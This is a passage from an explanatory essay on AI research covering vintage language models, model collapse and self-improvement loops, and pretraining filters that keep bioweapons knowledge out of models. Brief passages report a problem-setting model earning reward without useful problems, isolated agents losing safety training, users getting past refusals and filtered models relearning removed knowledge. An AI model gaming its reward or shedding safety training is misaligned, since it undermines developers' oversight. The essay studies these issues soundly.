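Michael Hla, an independent developer, has come closest to trying Hassabis's test. In a project called Machina Mirabilis, he trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion weights, on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at the beginnings of quantum theory and relativity. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, he followed pretraining with five passes over old physics texts, then instruction training, and finally reinforcement learning on making discoveries.

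Hla described the results of landmark experiments to the model and asked it to explain them. It sometimes answered that light is made of definite quantities of energy, which is roughly what Einstein proposed in 1905. It also suggested that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in a small region, the idea behind general relativity. Hla thought the model was too small to reason properly and called what he saw glimpses of intuition.

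His caution seems right, partly because both answers have older sources. Newton thought that light consisted of particles, and his followers defended the idea for a century. Physicists had known since Newton's time that gravity gives all objects the same acceleration. A model could repeat these ideas without inferring how they solve the problem, so it would be useful to know how often it gave wrong answers with equal confidence.

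The model also had some help. Luo and colleagues point out that its instruction training used answers written freely by modern language models. Those models were trained on text about physics after 1900, so the topics their answers explain could give hints even if the answers never mention Einstein. The questions also contain hints, because someone who knows quantum theory will ask about the experiments that led to it and leave out the many that led nowhere. Einstein had to choose the experiments himself, and choosing the right three out of a thousand for the model gives it log₂ 166,167,000, or about 27, bits of information.

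According to the same model card, some text from after 1900 also leaked into the training data of the standard version of GPT-1900, so Hla trained another version without it. The difficulty of Hassabis's test depends very much on the cutoff year. Hla has also made *GPT-1905*, which trained on about 40 billion tokens of text ending just before Einstein's first papers on relativity. By then the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published much of the mathematics of special relativity, so this model has less left to work out.

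Levine's team used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach talkie to answer questions, but then used a modern model, Claude, to rate its replies. After this training, an earlier version wrote in bulleted lists, like a web page. Luo's team was stricter and allowed answers to contain only words from an old source passage, apart from a few such as "the" and "this", but a modern model wrote many of the questions.

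### Orbits without gravity

A model could correctly predict the result of a new experiment without having found the theory behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard and MIT tested this by training a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict very accurately where the planets would go next.

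The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force acting on a planet. This should have been easy if the model had been using Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. When a program searched for a formula that fitted them, it found a different one for each sample of solar systems, and the formulas were complicated and made no physical sense.

A model can predict orbits without knowing about forces because every planet in such a simulation follows an ellipse. The model can fit an ellipse to the positions so far and continue along the curve. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in 1609, and Newton explained them by gravity in 1687. The ellipse predicts a planet's next position well, but it doesn't explain the tides or a falling apple, as Newton's law does.

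The positions contained enough information to reveal the law to a learner designed to find forces. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues had already recovered Newton's law of gravity from thirty years of positions of the real Sun, planets and moons. They used a neural network with Newton's laws of motion built in, followed by a search for a simple formula.

Ziming Liu and colleagues therefore changed how the transformer learned, in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). Vafa's model had treated positions as separate symbols, like words. Liu's predicted them as continuous numbers, and training added small errors to the earlier positions so that the model would learn to cope with its own mistakes. With these two changes it learned to fit good ellipses. The third change was to let it see only the last few positions, which are too few to fit an ellipse reliably. To predict the next one from the last two,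 it needed something like

x(next) ≈ 2x(now) − x(before) + at²

which is the apple equation rearranged. The model now had to work out the acceleration a at each point, and the researchers found Newton's force represented inside the network.

This is encouraging, because the changes aren't specific to gravity. But choosing them was a little like Hla's choice of experiments, because Liu's team knew that the answer was a force that depends only on where things are now, and so knew that taking away the model's memory would help. The same change would make the model worse at a problem where the past matters, such as predicting the next line of a novel. A boxed system working on an unsolved problem would have to try many such changes and would need a way to tell which of the resulting theories was right. Accuracy on the original data wouldn't be enough, since Vafa's model already had that.

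### Small models and bad scans

The vintage models' failures are weaker evidence about the best current systems than they seem. The table shows results from Luo and colleagues for models before any instruction training. Each score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model got right, and guessing would give about 25%. The last two columns cover a test of picking the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, first in modern English and then rewritten in an older style.

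| Model | Text ends | Weights | School science | Everyday scenes, modern style | Everyday scenes, older style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

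A model that answers barely half of a set of school science questions correctly is not going to discover general relativity. Qwen3-4B, a small model by modern standards, does much better than talkie in science with less than a third of the weights. Some of the questions may depend on science from after 1930, but comparing talkie's results with its twin's suggests that this explains only part of such a gap.

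A test's wording also affects the scores. Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie on everyday scenes falls from fifteen points to less than two when the scenes are written in the older style. Many tests of vintage models are in modern English, so they partly measure how well a model handles an unfamiliar style.

Training a model to answer questions can also bring out knowledge it already has. Luo's team asked talkie about historical events before 1931. It gave the correct year and some correct details for 2.9% of them before its instruction training and 34.5% afterwards. It probably didn't learn all of that history from the etiquette manuals and ratings used in the training. A model could likewise fail to answer a physics question because it has had little practice at answering questions.

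The quality of the text is also a problem. Nearly everything from before 1931 exists only on paper, and the software that turns scans into text makes many errors. In one passage of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* that talkie trained on, the Emerald City appears as "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies typed out by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software based on language models makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts, which the training data is meant to exclude.

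The best modern systems also learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning with a verifier, but vintage models have had little of this training. Einstein took eight years to develop his first idea about gravity into a finished theory, so a model's first answer seems a poor basis for judging whether it could make such a discovery.

Larger vintage models may give better evidence. In April, Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it in the summer, but in September Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest of its kind. Levine's team also estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would still be less than a tenth of what DeepSeek-V3 trained on, and a library that ends in 1911 would have even less. Because the supply of pre-1911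 text is limited, a much larger vintage model would also need other training data, perhaps text it generated itself.

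## Can a language model keep improving on data it makes itself?

A model trained on a library that ends in 1911 could write a million new pages, but it could base them only on the library and its own guesses. In a closed loop, a system learns only from data it produced, with no new information from outside. Some researchers have proved that certain closed loops make a model worse, while others have built loops that make a model better.

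### Why copying can't add facts

Suppose the library contains a single report of whether it rained in London on a certain day in 1850, and such reports are right 90% of the time. If rain and no rain were equally likely beforehand, the report provides about 0.53 of the one bit of information needed to be certain about the weather. A model could write a thousand new articles about that day, but all of them would depend on the one report, so together they would provide at most about 0.53 bits.

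The general rule is the data-processing inequality. Let X be the weather and Y the report, and let Z be anything computed from Y without another look at X. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Copying mistakes reduce it further. If the model writes one article and has a one in ten chance of misreading the report, the article is right 82% of the time and provides only 0.32 bits. A second model that trains on the article alone can't recover the information the first one lost.

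### How rare things disappear

A loop can also lose whole subjects by chance. If 1% of a model's writing is about beekeeping, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 random samples include nothing about it. A new model trained only on those samples would never write about beekeeping, and neither would any model trained on its output.

One way to measure diversity is the probability that two randomly chosen texts are about different subjects. If each generation exactly learns the proportions in N samples from the generation before, the expected diversity after t generations is

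D(t) = D(0) × (1 − 1/N)ᵗ

With 100 samples per generation, diversity halves in about 69 generations (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). Eventually, every sample is about the same subject. Biologists use the same formula to calculate how fast a small population loses genetic diversity.

With a million samples, halving the diversity would take about 693,000 generations, more than any developer will run. But large samples don't protect the rarest material. If something appears in one text in a million, the chance that a million samples don't include it is again about 37%. A language like Kalamang, which is almost absent from the web, would be among the first things lost.

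Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this process, which they call model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each language model on the output of the one before and found that the rare parts of the original data disappeared first. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

### Does every closed loop collapse?

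The computer scientist Hector Zenil goes further in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026), which argues that collapse is unavoidable under a certain condition. In his model, each generation trains on the mixture

αP + (1 − α)Q

where P is the true distribution of the data, Q is the distribution of the current model's output, and α is the share of the training signal that comes from outside. Zenil argues that if α falls to zero over time, two things go wrong. Diversity shrinks, as with the beekeeping, and the model's averages drift. Outside data pulls an average back towards its true value after each random error. Without that pull, the errors add up like the steps of someone wandering at random. Training several models on one another's output only delays the problem, because errors they share have nothing to correct them.

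Zenil uses this argument against the idea of a technological singularity, in which an AI would improve itself faster and faster until people could no longer follow what it was doing. He reasons that such an AI would depend less and less on anything outside itself, so α would fall to zero.

That step is doubtful because Zenil's own definition of outside signal includes results from a simulator and answers approved by an independent verifier. An AI could stop relying on people and still get all the outside signal it needed from a program that runs its code. Zenil accepts that, for this reason, his result doesn't apply to systems like AlphaZero, but he argues that no perfect verifier exists for language or the physical world. A verifier that learns from the model's output can collapse with it, and a model can learn to exploit a simple fixed test. These are good reasons to worry, but they concern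 which verifiers people can build, and we can't determine that by mathematics alone.

A later revision of the paper concedes that the condition on α was too strong. Even in Zenil's idealised model, with unlimited data in each generation, α can fall to zero without causing collapse if it falls slowly enough. For example, if α is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in successive generations, the weight of the model's original errors follows the same sequence, so the errors still shrink towards zero.

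Keeping the original data is also a simple way to prevent collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that models don't collapse if developers add each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data.

The calculation is easiest for a model that only has to estimate an average. Suppose each new batch of data adds a random error with variance σ². If every batch replaces the one before, the variance after n generations is nσ², which grows without limit. If the batches accumulate, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so it adds only σ²/n² to the variance. The total is then

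σ² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65σ²

however long the loop runs. A boxed system with an archive can do this without any connection to the outside, because the original data doesn't have to be new.

Keeping the archive prevents collapse but doesn't improve the model. In this example, the variance is still up to 64% higher than after the first batch. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which even a small share of synthetic text harmed models, including larger ones. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly pretraining a model on its own text helps only toy models. The gains that researchers did report depended on prompts and filters that people had designed.

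### Making hidden consequences usable

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Only one pair fits, so you need no further information to identify them, but most people would need a few minutes to find that they are 83 and 97.

Finding a number's factors doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the factors contain no more information than the number does. The inequality is about what someone with unlimited time could work out, but a real model has to answer in limited time. A model that trains on its own successful calculations can therefore learn to answer questions it couldn't answer before. A mathematician does something similar when proving a theorem from axioms, as AlphaZero did when it learned to play chess from the rules.

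So the vintage model can't work out whether it rained on that day in 1850, however much computation it uses, but it might still find a consequence of Riemann's geometry that no reader of the library had noticed.

A language model can improve on data it makes itself only if there is a way to tell which of its results are right. For example, a program can quickly check that 83 and 97 are factors of 8051 by multiplying them, without any human help.

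### A model that sets its own coding problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a closed loop in which a single language model both sets programming problems and solves them. Python runs the code and acts as the verifier.

Every problem has three parts: a program, an input and the output. Suppose the program removes the last letter of a word and reverses the rest. The input "stone" then gives the output "nots". The solver sees two of the parts and has to supply the third, which leads to three kinds of problem:

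- Given the program and "stone", predict the output.
- Given the program and "nots", find an input that produces it. ("Stony" is also correct, and Python can confirm this by running the program on it.)
- Given some inputs and their outputs, write a program that connects them.

For the first kind of problem, one round of training works like this:

- The model looks at a few problems it set earlier and writes a new program and input, with an instruction to make them different.
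- Python runs the program. If it works, the result becomes the official answer, and if it crashes, the problem is discarded.
- The model tries to solve the problem several times, and Python checks its answers.
- Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to make it better at both setting problems and solving them.

The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is right. The reward for setting a problem depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

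reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

A problem earns no reward if the solver always gets it right or never does. If the solver makes eight attempts, each with probability p of success, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26. The model therefore does best by setting problems it can solve about a quarter of the time. As it improves, those problems become too easy and it has to find harder ones, much as a Go program that plays itself always faces an opponent of its own strength.

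Zhao and colleagues tested the resulting models on programming and mathematics problems written by people. On average, their best model scored 1.8 percentage points higher than the previous best of its kind, although the earlier models had trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had chosen. Larger models gained more. Versions of a coding model with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively.

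The loop contained only coding problems, but the models also got better at mathematics. One model with 7 billion weights gained 10.9 points, and a code-specialised model of the same size gained 15.2. Expert code models that other researchers had trained with a verifier gained only 0.65 points on average. The skill of working through a problem step by step probably carries over from coding to mathematics.

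The "zero" in the name refers only to the data used in the loop. Each model had already been pretrained on a huge amount of human text and code, so it could read a problem in English and write Python before the loop began. In this respect the loop is closer to AlphaGo Lee, which started from human games, than to AlphaGo Zero.

A later comparison makes the results look less impressive. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested the released Absolute Zero models alongside the ordinary chat version of a Qwen model of the same size, which had been given the usual post-training. The chat version did better than the standard Absolute Zero model on four of five tests. On the hardest set of mathematics problems, it got 49.7% right and the Absolute Zero model got 32.8%. The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that the loop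 was not yet a full substitute for ordinary post-training.

### When the model marks its own work

Python can't check whether a history essay is accurate or whether a proof written in English is sound. A system with no verifier can try to judge its own answers instead. One method is to ask the model the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Another is to reward it for answers it is confident about.

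Voting works well if the errors are independent. If each answer is right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven will be right about 75% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time and the wrong answers are all the same, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time, and training on the majority answers will make the model worse. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so eleven of their answers provide less information than eleven independent ones.

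Rewarding confidence has a similar weakness, because it can make a model surer of a wrong answer. The model in Ortega's gambling experiment made the same kind of mistake when it treated its own pull of the arm as evidence. The reward can still be useful if the model is usually right when it is confident. In Qi's comparison, INTUITOR, which uses confidence as its only reward, scored 75% on one set of mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the standard Absolute Zero model.

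A better method is to ask the model to check each answer, since checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, it is easier to check the factors of 8,051 than to find them. Yuda Song and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this gap between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them is what makes self-improvement possible. If a model can pick out its better answers, it can train on them and produce more like them. But its ability to produce good answers then catches up with its ability to check them, and the improvement stops.

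Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned this idea into equations. Let S be the model's average uncertainty when it answers directly and V its uncertainty about the best of several answers after checking them, so lower numbers are better. In a simplified version, each falls at a rate proportional to the gap between them:

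dS/dt = −a(S − V) and dV/dt = −b(S − V)

Here a is larger than b, because answering improves faster than checking. The gap then shrinks by the same fraction in each round of training:

S − V = (S₀ − V₀) × e^(−(a − b)t)

where S₀ and V₀ are the values at the start.

Suppose S starts at 10 and V at 8, and checking improves half as fast as answering. When S has fallen by 4, V has fallen by 2, so both are at 6 and improvement stops. If checking didn't improve at all, both would end at 8. The final result therefore depends on how good the model is at checking at first and how much that skill grows during training.

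Sun and colleagues found that curves of this shape fitted their experiments well. But the equations describe the pattern of improvement without explaining why a neural network should follow it. They also measure uncertainty, so a model that grew more confident in its mistakes could appear to improve.

### Where the gains stopped

Qi and colleagues measured how much worse a model does when it marks its own work. In their puzzles, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. If Anna says "Ben and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, so she is lying and Ben must be a knight. With eight people there are 2⁸, or 256, combinations. Every puzzle has one solution, so the researchers could check the models' answers even though the models couldn't.

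A model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution several times. If a large enough majority of the verdicts on a solution agreed, the researchers accepted the majority verdict. Otherwise, they discarded the solution. They then trained the model to prefer the solutions it had judged correct to those it had judged incorrect. In a second version, the model could revise a solution it had judged incorrect, and the researchers trained it on the revision if it judged the new solution correct. For comparison, they also trained each model using the true answers.

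All the models in the table trained on puzzles with two or three people. The test used puzzles with two to eight people, and the table shows the percentage solved.

| Model and number of weights | Before training | Judging its own answers | Judging and revising | Training with the true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
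| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model hardly improved, because it was too poor a judge. The largest almost matched the result it got with the true answers, once it could revise its solutions. Other things besides size matter too, since the Qwen model improved much less than the smaller Gemma model, which has 4 billion weights.

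For the Gemma models, the third column gives the result from the best of four settings for how large a majority the verdicts needed. With the other three settings, the smallest model did worse than before training. A system without true answers to test itself against couldn't have known which setting to choose, so these figures make the closed loop look slightly better than it is.

The 4-billion-weight model was surprisingly bad at judging solutions. Given 50 correct solutions and 50 incorrect ones, it accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the incorrect ones, so it was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. A slight advantage may be enough to improve a model if it applies to many examples.

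Repeating the process helped less each time. The 4-billion-weight model scored 40.7% after one round of judging its own answers, 43.3% after two, and 44.1% after three. Starting with easy puzzles and moving on to harder ones raised its score to 44.8%. But a single round with the true answers, following the first round of judging itself, raised it to 53.2%.

The model also seemed to learn very little that was new. Training made it more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, but the share of puzzles it could solve at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed. It had become more consistent at finding solutions it could already find occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. Sharpening is useful, but it can't continue indefinitely, because a model can't do better than always choosing the best answer it can already produce.

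Gains were smaller on questions other than the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on 20,000 mathematics and science questions, many of which had no answer that a program could check. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on one set of mathematics problems and from 84.5% to 87.4% on problems that involve tables. It fell very slightly on easier school problems. Doubling the number of questions to 40,000 brought diminishing returns.

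All of these models are small compared with the best current ones. The results for the 12-billion-weight model suggest that a stronger model might make good use of its own judgement, but Qi and colleagues don't know whether the trend continues. Training with the true answers left almost half the puzzles unsolved, so even matching it would be a modest achievement.

A small amount of outside help may be useful even if it can't continue. Sun and colleagues found that it made little difference whether a limited number of judgements from a different model came early or late in training. In Qi's experiments, the 4-billion-weight model reached 53.3% when it judged its own answers to easy puzzles and then trained with true answers to harder ones. When it had true answers to the easy puzzles and judged itself on the harder ones, it reached at most 48.0%. The order might explain the difference, or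 true answers might help more on harder puzzles.

### What a closed loop needs

Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, offers a way to decide between the optimists and the pessimists. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024), he imagines a system with no inputs or outputs and an observer outside who wants it to get better at something. The observer can watch but can't intervene, so whatever tells the system how well it is doing must already be inside. Schaul argues that such a system can learn any skill if it meets three conditions:

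- The feedback inside the system tracks what the observer wants, and continues to do so.
- The system's data covers everything the observer cares about.
- The system has enough computing power and memory.

Retraining a model on its own text fails the first two conditions. The only feedback is how well the new model predicts the old model's words, which rewards resembling the old model rather than writing well, and the range of subjects shrinks. Zenil is right to be pessimistic about this kind of loop, whatever the exact condition on α.

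Schaul's example of a loop that could work is a machine searching for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The machine contains a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a model that earns a point for each new proof the checker accepts. The model can also invent smaller results and save them to use in later proofs. The checker's standard never changes, so it won't accept a bad argument, however persuasive the model makes it. Schaul notes that choosing mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

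A reliable verifier doesn't guarantee the second condition. The proof machine could spend years correctly proving trivial variations on one theorem. In Absolute Zero, Python checks whether an answer is right, but not whether the problem was worth solving. The model could keep setting long multiplications, which it would sometimes get wrong without learning much. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to a similar problem, in which the part of the system that sets the problems finds ways to earn its reward without setting useful ones.

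Progress can even reverse. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes training runs in which a model's score rises and then collapses, although the task stays the same. It links this to related work in which a model's answers become less varied as it learns, so it explores less and the updates that helped at first begin to do damage. The obvious remedy is to stop training at the peak. A system with a good verifier can find the peak by testing itself on problems it hasn't trained on, but one that relies on its own judgement of its answers may train past the peak without detecting the decline.

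Schaul suggests meeting both conditions with many "language games", each with its own rules and score. Designing a fair score for a debate, a negotiation or a proof is easier than designing one for intelligence in general. A critic would then choose which games the system plays. Schaul thinks this is manageable because the critic can try a game for a while and drop it if the results are bad. But the critic needs a standard for judging the results, and in a closed system that standard is fixed at the start. A learner can correct its behaviour in response to feedback but can't correct the feedback itself. Schaul himself says that people building a very powerful AI should keep checking it from outside.

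The problem affects a system's values as well as its skills. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* also cites a study in which an isolated group of AI agents that learned from one another gradually lost the safety training their developers had given them. A score that counts only solved problems doesn't reward a system for staying honest or careful while it solves them.

The third condition, enough capacity, matters less in Schaul's argument because he expects computing power to keep growing. It may matter more for a boxed system, since its builders can fix the amount of hardware. The Gemma results also show that a model may need a certain level of ability before the loop can start. The smallest model had the same puzzles and chance to judge its answers as the others, but it wasn't good enough at either solving or judging to benefit.

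So far, language models have acquired that starting ability from people. Absolute Zero, INTUITOR and Qi's experiments all began with models pretrained on human text. The models that Cowsik's team trained entirely on self-made programs are an exception, but they learned to predict English a little better and did not learn to reason in it. Schaul asks his readers to imagine what wisdom Socrates and his followers might have produced if they had talked undisturbed for thousands of years, but they would have started with the Greek they had learned from other people.

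## Can chosen knowledge be kept from an AI that learns from people?

A model that learns English from people's writing also learns whatever else they wrote about, from beekeeping to biological weapons. Its builders may want it to learn English and beekeeping without learning about biological weapons.

Developers usually restrict access to chosen knowledge after pretraining, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, however, and a user may find a way around the refusals. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. If the model had never learned the subject, a user who got past the refusals would find little there.

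### Leaving out part of biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured it with questions that are harmless in themselves but cover neighbouring subjects. Their filter worked like this:

- A language model drew up a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject.
- Software searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
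- The stricter version of the filter discarded all the rest. In a looser version, used for the last stage of training, a second model judged the remaining documents and discarded only those that were really about the subject, or about 5%.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model received the unfiltered data.

Testing whether a model is ignorant is surprisingly hard, because clues in the answer choices can help it guess. On the standard multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, the model had to rate each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing on this second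 test, and they lost little or nothing in general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The filtered models' lack of knowledge was also fairly durable. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, although the same training quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added to another model after pretraining. After training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, the filtered models still had much less knowledge of it than the unfiltered one. That is over ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood, but only about 0.05% of what the models had already been trained on. Someone with enough good text and time can evidently train a filtered model to relearn the subject.

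A model can also learn the filtered knowledge by reading about it. One test used 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer using the summary of a particular scientific paper. Given the summaries, the filtered models did well, because the filter had removed facts but left the ability to understand a paper. For a boxed system, whoever chooses the documents inside the box therefore also chooses what the system can know. A developer could keep the removed papers in a separate library and connect it only for trusted scientists.

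O'Brien's team also added false information about the subject to the training data, hoping to confuse the models further. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit hints in the questions.

Filtering seems to work better for keeping facts from a model than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers removed rude and hateful text from pretraining and found that the models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, while a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude.

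### Filtering word by word

Anthropic published a similar experiment in August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. This reduced the model's score on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, without a significant drop on other tests. Guessing would give 25%, so the model knew little even without the filter, and the filter removed a third of its advantage over guessing.

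Their experiment also shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. One classifier was the best at recognising harmful documents that a language model had written as test cases. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the filter no longer reduced the trained model's score on weapons.

Removing whole documents about a subject may not be the right approach, because a model can also learn the subject from fragments in other documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a few words of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual words and phrases from the training data. They chose medicine as a safe subject for testing the method, and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology.

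In the simpler version of their method, the model still sees the medical words but doesn't learn to predict them. The error in pretraining becomes

L = −Σₜ mₜ log₂ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for a medical word and 1 for any other. In the stricter version, a placeholder also hides the medical words from the model.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much less computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. With the stricter version, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. The model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but only slightly worse than usual on biology. When asked about bone cysts, it said they were a type of bacteria.

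The filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, it refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered other questions. Unfamiliar words were probably enough for it to identify medical questions. It was much worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so developers couldn't easily teach it different rules for each.

All these filters depend on labelling the text correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that is less affected by labelling mistakes. Text labelled as biology changes only a reserved set of weights, which the developers can remove after training. Biology text that the labels missed also tended to change mostly those weights. The method was tested on a model trained on Wikipedia and compared with two filters, one that dropped only biology articles and one that also dropped medicine,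 chemistry and earth science. It gave a better trade-off than either filter between removing biology and keeping other knowledge.

It is hard to say how much of this companies use. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the data for its open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, complains in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the big companies reveal almost nothing about their pretraining. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for particular harms to future training.

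Anthropic has since become more doubtful about filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. It found that removing only the most specific information had a fairly small effect, and that removing enough to matter would probably make a model much less useful to scientists. It hasn't given figures, so we can't tell whether its filters were worse than O'Brien's or its models were better able to compensate for the missing text. Larger models can do more with the text that remains, and they can look things up.

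### Naming a city from its distances

Even a perfect filter leaves traces of what it removes. If you deleted every document that mentioned Paris, the remaining documents would still show French railway lines that all seemed to meet at one unnamed place. A reader raised this objection in reply to O'Brien's summary of his work in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, and called such traces "shadows" of the missing knowledge. The reader argued that a good enough reasoner could put them together, and that the only way to prevent this would be to remove most of science or the ability to reason.

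Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested a simple version of this. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of distances, such as the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but no statement identified it as Paris. They added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, rounded the result, and used only cities at least 2,000 km away.

The data contain more than enough information to locate City 50337. If it is about 16,900 km from Sydney, it must lie in a ring some 400 km wide, which covers less than 2% of the Earth's surface. A distance from another city gives a second ring that crosses the first in two places, and a third distance usually rules one of them out. GPT-3.5 had distances from 500 cities, and I estimate that an ideal reasoner could have used them to place City 50337 to within about ten kilometres.

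GPT-3.5 did less well, naming the city correctly 56% of the time on average across five famous cities. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to pick a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%.

The model seems to have inferred the city during fine-tuning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer, it did no better than its baseline.

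When the hidden city was Ankara, the model identified it as Istanbul, even though it had distances to nearby Turkish cities. By Bayes' rule, it should have needed very little evidence to get this right. Suppose the model initially treated Istanbul as 100 times as likely as Ankara, because people write about Istanbul more, and each distance was five times as likely if the city was Ankara as if it was Istanbul. Three distances would multiply the odds by 125 and put Ankara ahead. The model had far more than three, so it had enough evidence but failed to use it properly.

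GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the cities task and better on three others, including working out from single tosses whether a coin was biased. Treutlein and colleagues still thought that models of the time were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous this way, because that would take much more complicated reasoning.

Later experiments have found models drawing broader conclusions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained only to make risky choices and could then report that they were risky. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds began to act more generally as if it were from the 19th century.

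Such conclusions can easily be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and found that the models link ideas that occur together, whether or not one causes the other. For example, a model that has read about several people who live in Lyon, speak French and own a parrot may reasonably conclude that Anna, who also lives in Lyon, speaks French, but it may also conclude without good reason that she owns a parrot. A boxed system that filled gaps in its knowledge this way might have no way to check the result.

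### Which missing facts can a system work out?

The city experiment was easier than recovering knowledge that a filter had removed. GPT-3.5's pretraining data included a great deal about Paris, so the model only had to connect a new label to a place it had already learned about. A model trained without any text about Paris could still infer that a large city was there, but not its name.

As with the video of the falling apple, the remaining data can reveal a fact only if the data would be different had the fact been different. If Paris were somewhere else, thousands of distances would be different too, but a safe could have a different combination without anything else in the library changing.

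| Missing fact | What the library still contains | Can a system work it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Where Paris is | Its distances from other cities, under a code name | Yes, from about three distances |
| The name "Paris" | Maps with the name removed | No |
| A proof of a theorem | The axioms | Yes in principle, but the search may be too long |
| The best oven temperature for a new kind of bread | Chemistry textbooks and recipes for other breads | Roughly, but someone has to bake it to be sure |
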